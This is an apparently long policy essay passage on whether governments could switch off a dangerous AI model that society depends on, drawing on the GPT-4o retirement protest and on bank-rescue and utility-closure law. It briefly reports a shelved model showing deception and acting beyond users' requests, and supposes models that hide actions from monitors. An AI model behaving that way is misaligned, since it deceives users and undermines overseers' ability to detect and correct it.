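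Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of that protest. About 13% described reliance on the model for work, while 27% expressed attachment to it, often as a friend or companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what a vocal minority felt. Lai also thinks that OpenAI helped turn private complaints into a campaign about users' rights by making the change without giving users a choice. The posts are consistent with this explanation, but correlations among them cannot show what caused the campaign.

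On 29 January 2026, in its second attempt to retire GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that the model would leave ChatGPT. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that complaints about GPT-5 had shaped its newer models. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions. This time OpenAI removed the model despite the objections, on 13 February, though it let software developers keep using an older version.

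The protest only delayed the retirement by about six months. OpenAI could give in fairly easily in August because it still had the weights and no emergency required it to refuse. By February, nearly all users had switched to other models. A campaign during a real emergency might fail for the same reasons, or it might do much better if hospitals and banks joined it.

GPT-4o raised some safety concerns about how it treated people, though it was not dangerous in the way an AI that hides its actions from monitors would be. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 for being too flattering, and later presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5. The quality that worried the company was close to the one users were defending. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead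 users to oppose its retirement. This can happen even if the model does not aim to preserve itself.

OpenAI and the protesters were on opposite sides here because OpenAI expected most of its customers to use the successor. A developer that had to withdraw its best model with nothing to replace it would lose revenue, and would probably join its customers in arguing for delay. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have an incentive to resist some regulation to protect future profits, and they cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes.

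### Stopping before anyone depends on it

OpenAI had a much easier decision with GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

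The decision still cost OpenAI whatever the launch would have earned, and the company had described Astra as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science. But no hospital had to find a replacement, and no customer had built a product on the model. If OpenAI had discovered the same behaviour a year after release, the safety evidence would have been the same, but withdrawing the model would have been far more expensive. Developers therefore have a strong reason to run their most demanding tests before launch, although some problems will presumably appear only in use.

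### A simple model of the decision

A simple model shows how much dependence could matter. Let p be the chance of a disaster if the system stays on, L the loss from that disaster and C the loss from switching off. Suppose that switching off removes the danger completely. The expected loss from leaving the system on is pL, so switching off is worthwhile when pL > C. Officials should therefore act when p is above the threshold p\* = C/L.

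Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion.

| Illustrative case | Cost of switching off | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Few essential users | $10 billion | 1% |
| Deep reliance, no fallback | $200 billion | 20% |
| Deep reliance, working fallback | $20 billion | 2% |

The system is equally dangerous in all three cases. If engineers put the chance of disaster at 5%, officials should switch it off in the first and third cases and leave it on in the second. Leaving it on would be reasonable given the cost of a shutdown, but it would mean accepting a 5% risk of a trillion-dollar disaster because nobody had prepared a fallback.

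The longer a shutdown is delayed, the greater the chance of disaster. If each day the system runs carries a 0.5% chance of disaster, the chance of one within 30 days is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. Within 180 days it is about 59%. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, a 30-day wait carries an expected loss of roughly $140 billion, seven times the cost of switching off with a fallback in place.

A short delay can still make sense if engineers use the time to build a fallback. Suppose that officials could switch the system off today at a cost of $200 billion, or wait until the fallback is ready and then switch it off for $20 billion. If the fallback takes 30 days, the expected cost of waiting is about $157 billion, including both the risk of disaster and the later shutdown, so waiting is better. If it takes 180 days, the expected cost is about $602 billion. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile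 only if the fallback takes less than about 40 days. Dependence therefore gives officials a respectable reason to delay, but it is a good reason only while someone is building the fallback.

A badly run review could also go wrong without any lobbying. An official might reconsider the case every month and count only the risk over the coming month. With no fallback, the threshold is 20% and the month's risk is 14%, so the official leaves the system on. If the official repeats this reasoning every month, the chance that the disaster has happened by the end of a year is about 84%. The official's mistake is comparing the full harm of a shutdown with only one month of its benefit.

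### Where designation would enter the calculation

Designation could make switching off a model more or less disruptive. If a lead agency mapped which services use a model and paid for fallbacks, the threshold in the example could fall from 20% to 2%. If customers took the status as an official assurance that the model would always be available, they might drop their fallbacks and push the threshold back up. A company that expected the government to rescue it might also prepare less.

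Critical infrastructure status could also affect how much proof officials need to shut down an AI system. Designation sets no standard of proof today, but suppose a future law let a court block a shutdown order unless disaster was more likely than not. The legal threshold would then be 50%, even if a fallback had lowered the probability at which shutdown becomes worthwhile to 2%. Between 2% and 50%, the government could not order a shutdown even though it would be worthwhile.

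Delay could come from consultation, a permission process or an appeal. In the example, a thirty-day delay carries a 14% chance of disaster, though it might sound quick to an agency that normally takes a year to write a rule. A law could avoid most of the delay by letting officials suspend the model first and hold the hearing afterwards.

The model leaves out a lot, and its worst weakness is probably that nobody knows p. There is no long record of similar disasters to estimate it from, and two competent experts could differ by a factor of ten, which would often put them on opposite sides of the threshold. The daily risk is also unlikely to stay constant. It might jump when the system gets access to new tools or detects that engineers are preparing to shut it down.

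L and C are also hard to separate. A model connected to thousands of hospitals and banks is expensive to remove, but it could also do more damage, so wider use might raise both L and C and leave the threshold roughly where it was. If the possible disaster includes human extinction, $1 trillion is far too low a value for L. With L at $100 trillion, a $200 billion shutdown is worthwhile once the chance of disaster reaches 0.2%.

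Switching the system off may also leave some of the danger, because copies of the model may be running elsewhere. If a shutdown removes only half the expected loss, the threshold doubles, and the 20% case becomes 40%. The harm from a shutdown also falls on different people from those who would benefit. The news can report on a patient whose treatment is delayed, but nobody can point to a disaster that a shutdown prevented. An official worried about blame could therefore demand much stronger evidence than the calculation requires.

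The model also treats the loss from switching off as a single amount, though much of it builds up over time. A two-day suspension while engineers investigate might cause little disruption and would still stop the system for those two days. If a system can be switched off and restarted with little disruption, the threshold for stopping it temporarily should therefore be much lower than the threshold for stopping it permanently.

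### Could reliance become irreversible?

Kulveit and colleagues, whose concern is broader than the removal of one model, argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also by being hard to do without.

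If AI takes over more of the work, people lose some of the influence they have because firms and states depend on them. Firms that keep humans closely involved lose business to firms that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. A state that gets its revenue from AI profits has less need to please its citizens, as in some oil states. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion. All of this could happen without any AI system plotting it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

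The argument implies that C could keep rising as manual skills disappear, while the people who would suffer from the disaster lose influence over the shutdown decision. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI autonomy in some areas and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around them grows with the AI's value. But they also believe that people can still intervene now.

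No particular model is likely to become permanent, because developers replace models often. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025 and retired its main versions from ChatGPT in February 2026. The GPT-5.1 models followed on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI has also offered a limited transition period to organisations whose workflows rely on an older model, as it explains in *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Customers who have to change models several times a year get regular practice at switching.

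Rival models are also often close substitutes. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, so nearly everyone else had evidently found something they could work with. Wu fairly objects that a newer version may not replace the old one for people who have built habits around it, but most of those people could still get their work done. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is a harder test of whether one model can replace another than a consumer subscription is. Officials can also act on a suspicion, because a withdrawal is reversible.

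These objections work well against the idea that society could become stuck with one model, but less well against Kulveit and colleagues' worry about reliance on AI in general. A company that has moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 may be more dependent on AI than when it started. If investigators found the same hidden behaviour in a developer's last four models, or in the leading models of several developers, the obvious substitutes would be under suspicion too, and customers would need older software or trained people.

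Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory itself includes the feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out the feedback that would slow the process. In his view, it shows a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", when history suggests that people would notice, organise and fight about it. Trends could then branch or reverse. He admits that his historical comparisons are mainly heuristic, so they cannot show that the opposition would win or arrive in time.

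Jedlička is probably right that people would fight over AI, which makes a smooth slide into irreversible reliance less likely. But they might fight to keep a system on as well as to switch it off. Members of the #keep4o campaign organised against a technology company because they wanted the model left on.

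## What do banks that were too big to fail show?

Governments have often promised to let large banks fail and then rescued them. These banks are usually called "too big to fail", though size is only part of the reason governments rescue them.

A finance minister wants banks to believe that the government won't rescue them, because managers and lenders take more care when they expect to lose money if their bank fails. A promise not to rescue them is easy to make while every bank is healthy. But suppose a bank gets into trouble, and a rescue would cost $50 billion while an uncontrolled collapse would cost the economy $400 billion. Breaking the promise would then save $350 billion. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent because the government gains by making it and later gains by breaking it.

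Lenders who expect a bank to be rescued charge it less interest and ask fewer questions, so it can borrow more and grow. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. A bigger bank would do more damage if it collapsed, so its growth makes a rescue more likely.

The same expectation could lead hospitals to drop their fallbacks for an AI model. If most of them did, the government really couldn't switch the model off without causing serious harm.

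### Lehman Brothers and AIG

In March 2008 the US Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Six months later officials declined to put public money into a larger investment bank, Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy on 15 September with $639 billion in assets. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that savers treated as nearly as safe as cash, held $785 million of Lehman's debt and could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors rushed to pull money out of similar funds.

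The next day the government abandoned the policy of letting giant firms fail, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage investments. The government took a stake of nearly 80%, and its total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion.

The Treasury later reported a gain of almost $23 billion from rescuing AIG. But many of AIG's trading partners also recovered their money in full, so they had little reason to be more careful next time.

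People still argue about why Lehman was different. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, said the law did not allow the Fed to lend to Lehman because the bank lacked enough collateral. The economist Laurence Ball later went through Lehman's accounts and concluded that it probably had enough, and that political pressure influenced the decision. Whoever is right, officials who would prefer not to act have a reason to say that the law prevents them from acting. That is also a reason for caution when an official says that a dangerous AI model legally cannot be switched off.

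### Making failure affordable

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tried to make the failure of a large firm cheap enough for a government to tolerate. If planning cut the cost of the collapse in the example from $400 billion to $40 billion, letting the bank fail would be cheaper than the $50 billion rescue, and lenders would have reason to believe the government's promise not to rescue it. Similarly, a fallback for an AI model makes switching the model off worthwhile at a lower level of risk.

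The Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can designate a financial company other than a bank as systemically important if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and holds it to stricter standards. The largest banks must meet such standards because of their size, without a vote.

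These firms also have to write resolution plans, or living wills, for winding themselves up without stopping essential functions. A plan sets out which parts of the firm perform those functions, who could take them over, and how to keep staff and computer systems working during the process. Regulators can reject inadequate plans, and in April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, found that the plans of five large banks were not credible. One of the five, Wells Fargo, had still not fixed its plan by December, so the regulators restricted its expansion.

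Ordinary bankruptcy is slow and can freeze payments that other firms need. Dodd-Frank therefore added orderly liquidation, which lets the FDIC take control of a failing financial company if its bankruptcy would endanger the wider financial system. If the company objects, a federal court has 24 hours to rule. This suggests that a legislature can give a company a hearing without allowing months of delay.

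The FDIC already had a similar tool for banks. It can create a bridge bank, a temporary bank that takes over the failed bank's deposits and much of its business. The bridge bank can open as soon as the next working day, so customers can keep paying their bills. The shareholders' claims stay with the failed bank and are usually worthless.

### MetLife's escape from designation

The Council designated only four companies under its power over non-banks: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. MetLife, a life insurer, challenged its designation in court, and Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned it in March 2016. She found that the Council had considered what would happen if MetLife got into trouble without assessing how likely that was, although the Council's own guidance called for this. It had also refused to weigh the costs of designation to the company. The government appealed but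 dropped the appeal in January 2018.

The other three designations ended with less dispute. The Council released GE Capital in June 2016, after it had sold much of its business, then AIG in 2017 and Prudential in October 2018. That left no company designated under this power.

MetLife fought its label as a "systemically important" company because the label brought supervision and costs. AI industry groups are lobbying for critical infrastructure status, which mostly brings help. If that status also required AI companies to write a credible plan for withdrawing each major model, some of these groups would presumably lose interest in it.

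The ruling also poses a problem for anyone who wants to order a shutdown. The Council lost partly because it had not estimated how likely the bad event was, and officials worried about an AI model would usually lack such an estimate too. A regulator who relied only on how severe the disaster would be could face a similar challenge, unless the law plainly allowed a decision on that basis.

Kutler (2024), in *Is the ‘Too Big to Fail’ Designation Too Constricting?*, reports that the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, recommended that the Council also designate AI services whose failure could threaten the American financial system. The power the Council used on MetLife covers only companies that mainly do financial business, so it presumably would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Rohit Chopra, then head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, thought existing law might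 instead allow the government to designate the big cloud companies as "systemically important utilities".

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology firms and their investors and had about $209 billion in assets. It was not on the list of banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, which is kept by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body that coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. According to the FSB's review, *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), SVB's customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023 and were ready to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

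On Friday the FDIC followed the normal rules. It protected insured deposits and told customers with larger balances that they would get part of their uninsured money within a week and a certificate for the remainder. Over the weekend a second bank, Signature, also ran short of money, and officials feared that customers would flee every bank with many uninsured deposits. On Sunday the government invoked an exception to those rules for systemic risk, which let the FDIC protect every depositor at both banks.

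Shareholders got no such protection and lost their investments. The FDIC replaced the managers and ran both businesses through bridge banks. It sold SVB's deposits and loans within two weeks. Protecting the uninsured deposits at the two banks cost an estimated $15.8 billion, which the law required the FDIC to recover from other banks.

The government stepped in even though SVB had no designation. The FSB concluded that officials acted less because of SVB's size than because other banks had similar businesses and funding. So even if a government refused to designate AI companies as critical infrastructure, it might not let one fail.

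Officials may rescue a service they had judged dispensable when its customers are about to lose it. SVB's UK subsidiary had only about £11.6 billion in assets, and the Bank of England had judged that it performed no critical functions. The Bank of England planned an ordinary insolvency and announced on Friday that it would go ahead unless something changed. By Monday it had used its emergency powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, so that customers could keep using their accounts. Many of the subsidiary's customers were young technology companies that both saved with it and borrowed from it.

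Both the banks and their regulators had prepared little. SVB had filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022, and regulators were still reviewing it when the bank collapsed. Signature had not filed one. SVB also had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's lending facility for banks, and it lacked the right arrangements when it needed the money. A hospital would have the same problem if it had never connected its backup AI model to its records.

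SVB fits the theory of moral hazard less well than AIG does. Customers who were confident of a rescue would have had no reason to withdraw $40 billion in a day. Many had probably not thought much about the insurance limit until that week.

### Credit Suisse

Switzerland was much better prepared. Its financial regulator, FINMA, had worked for months with American and British authorities on a plan for Credit Suisse, one of the world's systemically important banks. The plan relied on "bail-in", which makes a failing bank's investors pay for its repair. FINMA would have cancelled the existing shares, turned more than 50 billion Swiss francs of debt into new shares and appointed new managers. It calculated that the bank would then reopen on Monday 20 March 2023 with far more capital than it needed. FINMA sent near-final documents to the foreign authorities on Saturday 18 March.

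The government chose to have Credit Suisse sold to its rival UBS instead. UBS paid 3 billion francs in its own shares, and an emergency decree let the deal go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders. The state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets once UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in loans, half of it with a government guarantee. UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August, after Credit Suisse had repaid its government-backed loans, so the public took on a large risk but did not have to cover any losses.

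The Swiss authorities feared that forcing losses on bondholders a week after SVB's collapse would spread the panic. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, was unwilling to let Switzerland be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). Most of the foreign officials and private-sector representatives who spoke to a Swiss expert group thought the danger of a wider crisis was considerably smaller than the authorities feared, but there is no way to test who was right.

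The FSB judged the reforms favourably, arguing that the plan had given the Swiss "an executable alternative", which FINMA would have used if the merger talks had failed. That is a benefit, since a government with only one option has to accept the buyer's terms. But other banks have less reason to believe in a plan that officials avoid in the case it was written for. Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, had already listed the politics of bank resolution among the gaps in the reforms.

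Swiss law allowed the bail-in and the documents were nearly finished, so the main obstacle was the judgement and nerve of the people in charge. An AI developer could likewise have legal permission and a tested procedure for withdrawing a model, yet find that no minister wants to be the first to approve it. Earlier practice at withdrawing a smaller system would help.

The plan also had a practical weakness, because FINMA had prepared only for bail-in. It had not planned to sell the whole bank under its resolution powers because Credit Suisse seemed too large and complicated. The FSB now advises authorities to have more than one method ready. The emergency decree also shows that a government can change the law quickly when it wants to. Switzerland removed the shareholders' vote over a weekend, and another government could presumably remove or create a legal obstacle to shutting down a model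 about as fast.

### How well the bank reforms work

Two years before these failures, the FSB (2021) had found that the reforms reduced moral hazard and made large banks safer to wind up. It relied on indirect evidence, such as how investors priced the risk of losses, because few banks had gone through the process. Those investors seem to have believed the promise that the government later broke. The prevailing view among the 13 large investors interviewed for the 2023 review was that Credit Suisse's bondholders should have expected losses under the plan.

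Funding for failing banks is still a weak point. *Public support for bank resolution*, which the Bank for International Settlements published in July 2025, accepts that public resources may sometimes be needed on top of what investors and the industry pay. In October 2026 the FSB rated how 19 jurisdictions would fund a failing bank once its own resources ran out. Only the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong fully met the standard, according to Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026). The FSB rated the European Union's banking union "materially non-compliant", and Colliander (2026) notes in *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg* that Nordea alone is nine times the size of the union's rescue fund. Bautzer (2026) reports in *How to ensure the next Credit Suisse fails ‘well’* that regulators also plan to change the rules after critics complained that officials had ignored living wills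 in earlier collapses.

Preparing for bank failures has had mixed results after some fifteen years of work, even with an international standard and regulators whose main job it is, and there has been much less preparation for AI.

### Would the government rescue an AI company?

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the federal government could guarantee some of the borrowing behind the company's expansion. Under a loan guarantee, the government repays the lenders if the borrower can't. According to Common Dreams, Friar said a guarantee could "drop the cost of the financing" and let OpenAI take on more debt, and she answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips.

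She withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments", as quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the next day that the company did not have or want guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI", and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quoted unnamed officials saying much the same.

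Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured. In a letter to Sacks published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she wrote that OpenAI had been pushing for bigger tax incentives and loan guarantees for AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025) also mentions an OpenAI policy document that asked for data centres to qualify for manufacturing incentives, though incentives for building something are very different from a rescue.

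Sacks made his promise of no bailout when no large AI company was failing, which is when such promises are easiest to make. His reason was more persuasive than the promise. Tangermann quotes him in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry* as saying, "If one fails, others will take its place." If rivals could take over a developer's customers quickly, its failure would do the public little harm and the government could let it fail. Officials could test this by having some hospitals and banks switch AI suppliers for a day.

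But a rival can take over a failed AI developer's customers without taking over its debts. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to another. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a developer that uses the money to buy its chips. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

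The Bank was warning about vulnerability and did not predict a bailout. Many of the borrowers are large and profitable enough to lose a great deal on AI without going bankrupt. Still, the more of this debt pension funds and insurers hold, the harder it would be for the White House to keep its promise.

The Bank also worries about financial firms relying on the same technology and suppliers, and it cites recent incidents in which AI agents proved hard to control. Some officials at a regulator might therefore want an AI service stopped for safety reasons while their colleagues worry about the effect on the developer's bonds.

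### Rescuing the company and keeping the model

Whether to rescue a developer and whether to keep its model running are separate decisions, although people will be tempted to treat them as one. A bankrupt developer's model could keep running if an administrator continued to pay the cloud provider and sold the weights to a competitor. A government could also switch off a dangerous model and lend the developer enough money to survive without it.

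The government could take the second option without rewarding a company for having built something dangerous. It could treat the company as the FDIC treated SVB, by looking after the customers, letting the shareholders lose their money and replacing the managers. Lenders and suppliers would have less reason to fight the shutdown if they knew that it would not bring down the whole company, which would reduce one source of political pressure. The owners would still have a strong reason to avoid needing a shutdown.

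Letting an AI developer go bankrupt carries its own safety risk. An administrator's job is to raise money for creditors, which could mean selling the model's weights, since they may be the company's most valuable asset. The engineers who monitor the model cost money and might leave. If a government refuses to bail out the developer, the model could therefore keep running under a new owner who knows less about how it behaves.

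### Where AI differs from a bank

A failing bank usually has a financial problem. Its payment systems work and its staff are competent, so a bridge bank can take them over and keep operating with new owners and enough money. In a safety shutdown, the model itself is the problem, even if the company's finances are healthy. A "bridge developer" that kept running the same weights would preserve the danger, so customers need a fallback. A central bank can create loans over a weekend, but nobody can create a fallback that quickly.

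Bank authorities closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and used the weekend to get it ready to reopen on Monday, so most customers missed few or no working days. But hospitals and power grids run through the weekend, so a fallback for an AI system they depend on has to take over while the system is in use.

Bank failures also force officials to decide quickly. Once depositors have withdrawn all of a bank's cash, it will default within days, whether or not the government is ready. A dangerous AI model could stay profitable and keep its customers, so officials would face no such deadline. Those customers may also ask for more time before a shutdown.

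Official indicators can mislead about both banks and AI systems. On 15 March 2023 FINMA and the Swiss central bank said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later FINMA judged that the bank was no longer viable. AI developers have no measure as well established as a capital ratio, and a model that hides its actions from monitoring software might pass its safety tests until someone discovers what it is hiding.

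## Why can a utility not simply close a power station or end a service?

Utility law contains the clearest legal barriers to a shutdown. A pipeline company might be willing and able to close a line, but it would break the law if it did so without permission. Bank regulators mostly want deposits and payments to continue, and another bank can provide them. Utility customers often have only one set of pipes or wires, so lawmakers have required the company that owns them to keep providing service.

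### The duty to serve

English and American courts traditionally required innkeepers, ferry operators and some other businesses to serve anyone who could pay. American lawmakers built on that tradition when they regulated railways, gas, electricity and telephones. A company typically received a monopoly in its area and could charge enough to cover its costs and earn a reasonable profit. In return it had a duty to serve every customer there on fair terms.

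That duty would mean little if the company could leave whenever it found a better use for its money, so lawmakers also required it to get permission before ending service, which lawyers call abandonment or discontinuance. This requirement creates a true continuity duty, much stronger than the recovery planning required by European and Australian infrastructure law.

| Service | Who decides | Test for stopping | Usual time |
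|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate gas pipelines (Natural Gas Act, section 7(b)) | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | The gas supply is too depleted to justify continuing, or public convenience or necessity permits abandonment | No general deadline; often many months, with a faster procedure for some smaller facilities |
| Telephone service (Communications Act, section 214) | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Stopping will not harm public convenience and necessity, now or in future | Traditionally automatic after 31 days, or 60 for dominant carriers, unless the FCC steps in |
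| Rail lines (49 U.S.C. 10903) | Surface Transportation Board | Public convenience and necessity require or permit it, taking account of rural and community development | About 110 days for a full application; about 50 for a line without local traffic for two years |

"Public convenience and necessity" is vague enough to give regulators a lot of discretion. In practice they compare what customers would lose with what the company would save, and much depends on whether customers have an adequate alternative. Approval is therefore often easier to get once someone has arranged one.

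The process can take longer than the table shows. For example, when a railway applies to abandon a line, someone else can offer to buy or subsidise it, and the Board can set the terms if the two sides disagree. However, the FCC began loosening its procedure in 2025, mainly so that companies could retire old copper networks faster.

A company's duty to supply a service may outlast its contracts. In *California v. Southland Royalty* (1978), a 50-year lease on gas land in Texas had expired, and the owners wanted to sell the gas inside the state for a higher price. The Supreme Court held that the gas had to keep flowing to the interstate market until the federal regulator agreed otherwise. If a legislature copied this rule for AI, a developer could not retire a model just by letting its customers' contracts expire.

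### When the service loses money

The Constitution limits the duty. Brooks-Scanlon, a Louisiana lumber company, also had a small railway that lost money. The state's railroad commission ordered it to keep running the trains, and Louisiana's highest court upheld the order because the business as a whole could bear the loss. The US Supreme Court reversed in 1920. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a carrier "cannot be compelled to carry on even a branch of business at a loss". The company did not have to spend its sawmill profits on a railway for people who were unwilling to pay for it.

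The protection *Brooks-Scanlon* gives to companies running a service at a loss is limited. In 1930 the Court let South Carolina stop a company from dropping its unprofitable trams while keeping the electricity business covered by the same franchise. A state can also remove the loss by allowing higher prices or paying a subsidy. *Brooks-Scanlon* would not help a developer that wanted to withdraw a dangerous AI model that was still profitable.

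AT&T has a duty to serve in much of California. As the "carrier of last resort" there, it must offer basic telephone service to anyone who wants it. In March 2023 it asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to release it from this duty, arguing that customers could use mobile phones or internet calling. The commission refused in June 2024, mainly because AT&T had not shown that another company was willing and able to take over. Residents of areas with poor mobile coverage had told the commission that they needed their landlines in emergencies such as wildfires. The commission then began a separate review of whether the rules were out of date.

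AT&T lost because a minority of Californians still had no good substitute for a landline, even though most no longer relied on one. OpenAI did not have to meet such a test when it retired GPT-4o. Under a rule like California's, a regulator would have had to ask whether the model's remaining users had an adequate alternative, and some would have said no.

### How power stations stay open

The Federal Power Act has no equivalent of section 7(b) for coal and gas power stations, but grid operators and governments can delay their closure in other ways.

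The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid in much of the Midwest. According to Utility Dive, a trade publication, owners there need MISO's permission to retire a generating unit, and MISO first studies whether the closure would make the grid less reliable. If it would, MISO can sign a special contract with the owner to keep the unit running until there is a solution, such as a new power line.

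These contracts can last for years. Brandon Shores, a coal plant near Baltimore, was due to close in 2025, but its owner agreed to run it until 2029 while other companies built new transmission lines. The delay is long, but the contract addresses a particular problem that those companies are working to fix. A government could keep an AI model in service on similar terms while hospitals built a fallback, if the model was safe enough to leave on for that long.

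California delayed the closure of Diablo Canyon, its last nuclear power station, by changing the law. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, had agreed with environmental groups and unions in 2016 to close its two reactors when their licences expired in 2024 and 2025, and the state's utility regulator approved the plan in 2018. Then a heatwave in August 2020 led to blackouts. In September 2022 the legislature passed a law to keep the reactors open until 2029 and 2030, with a state loan of up to $1.4 billion. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had earlier supported the closure, pushed for the extension.

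Diablo Canyon's owner was willing to close the plant on a set date and the regulator had approved the closure, but the state reversed the decision when electricity was short. The reversal was fairly open, since legislators voted on it, set new closing dates and decided how much to lend.

### The J.H. Campbell coal plant

The federal government has kept a coal plant in Michigan open despite much less agreement. Consumers Energy, its main owner, announced in 2021 that it would close the 1,420-megawatt J.H. Campbell plant on 31 May 2025, 15 years before the end of its design life, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-25-9* (2025). MISO approved the closure in March 2022, and Michigan's utility regulator also approved it. Canary Media reports that the closure was part of a strategy to save customers $600 million through 2040.

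On 23 May 2025, eight days before the plant was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to keep running for 90 days. He used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which applies whenever the secretary "determines that an emergency exists" (quoted in Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*). The secretary can then require a plant to generate electricity without first giving notice or holding a hearing. Orders that might conflict with environmental law can last only 90 days at a time, but the secretary can renew them.

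The stated emergency was a possible electricity shortage. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-25-7* (2025) explains that Wright had determined that MISO would probably have little spare capacity that summer when demand was high or generators produced little. Power Magazine's *DOE Issues Rare Emergency Order to Delay Michigan Coal Plant Retirement* (2025) notes that this order was pre-emptive, while most recent orders under section 202(c) had responded to emergencies already under way, such as hurricanes.

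Consumers Energy paused its work on closing the plant. Wright renewed the order that August and has renewed it roughly every three months since. His seventh order runs from 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027, which would keep the plant open more than 20 months past its planned closing date.

The reasons given for the orders have changed with the seasons. The latest order is about winter. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) cites a report by FERC and the organisations that set reliability standards, which found that the previous winter's storms showed the need for plants like Campbell. Wright said that keeping such plants available had "prevented blackouts and likely saved lives". The department's *Order No. 202-26-22*, the fifth in the series, adds that a coal plant is hard to restart once it has retired.

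That last argument is a good one. If officials aren't sure whether they will need a plant, it makes sense to avoid a step they can't easily reverse. The argument from the storms is less convincing, because a plant can run during a storm without being needed to keep the lights on. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026), a press release from lawyers for some of the challengers, maintains that nobody needed the plant's electricity at any point in the first year. Earthjustice has an interest in the case, but two MIT economists, Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee, also joined a court brief arguing that the first order was unnecessary (Olson, Sercy and Norris, *Niskanen Center files amicus brief in federal suit over DOE's intervention*, 2026).

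### What the delay costs and who pays

Keeping the plant open had cost more than $248 million by June 2026, or about $642,000 a day, according to Earthjustice, which cited the company's financial filings. *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (ABC News, 2026) put the cost at about $259 million in September. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that by November the company said it had spent more than $300 million. A lawyer for Consumers Energy gave the appeals court a much lower net figure of $43 million, according to Canary Media. The lawyer may have subtracted the plant's earnings or money the company had already recovered, although those deductions would have to be large.

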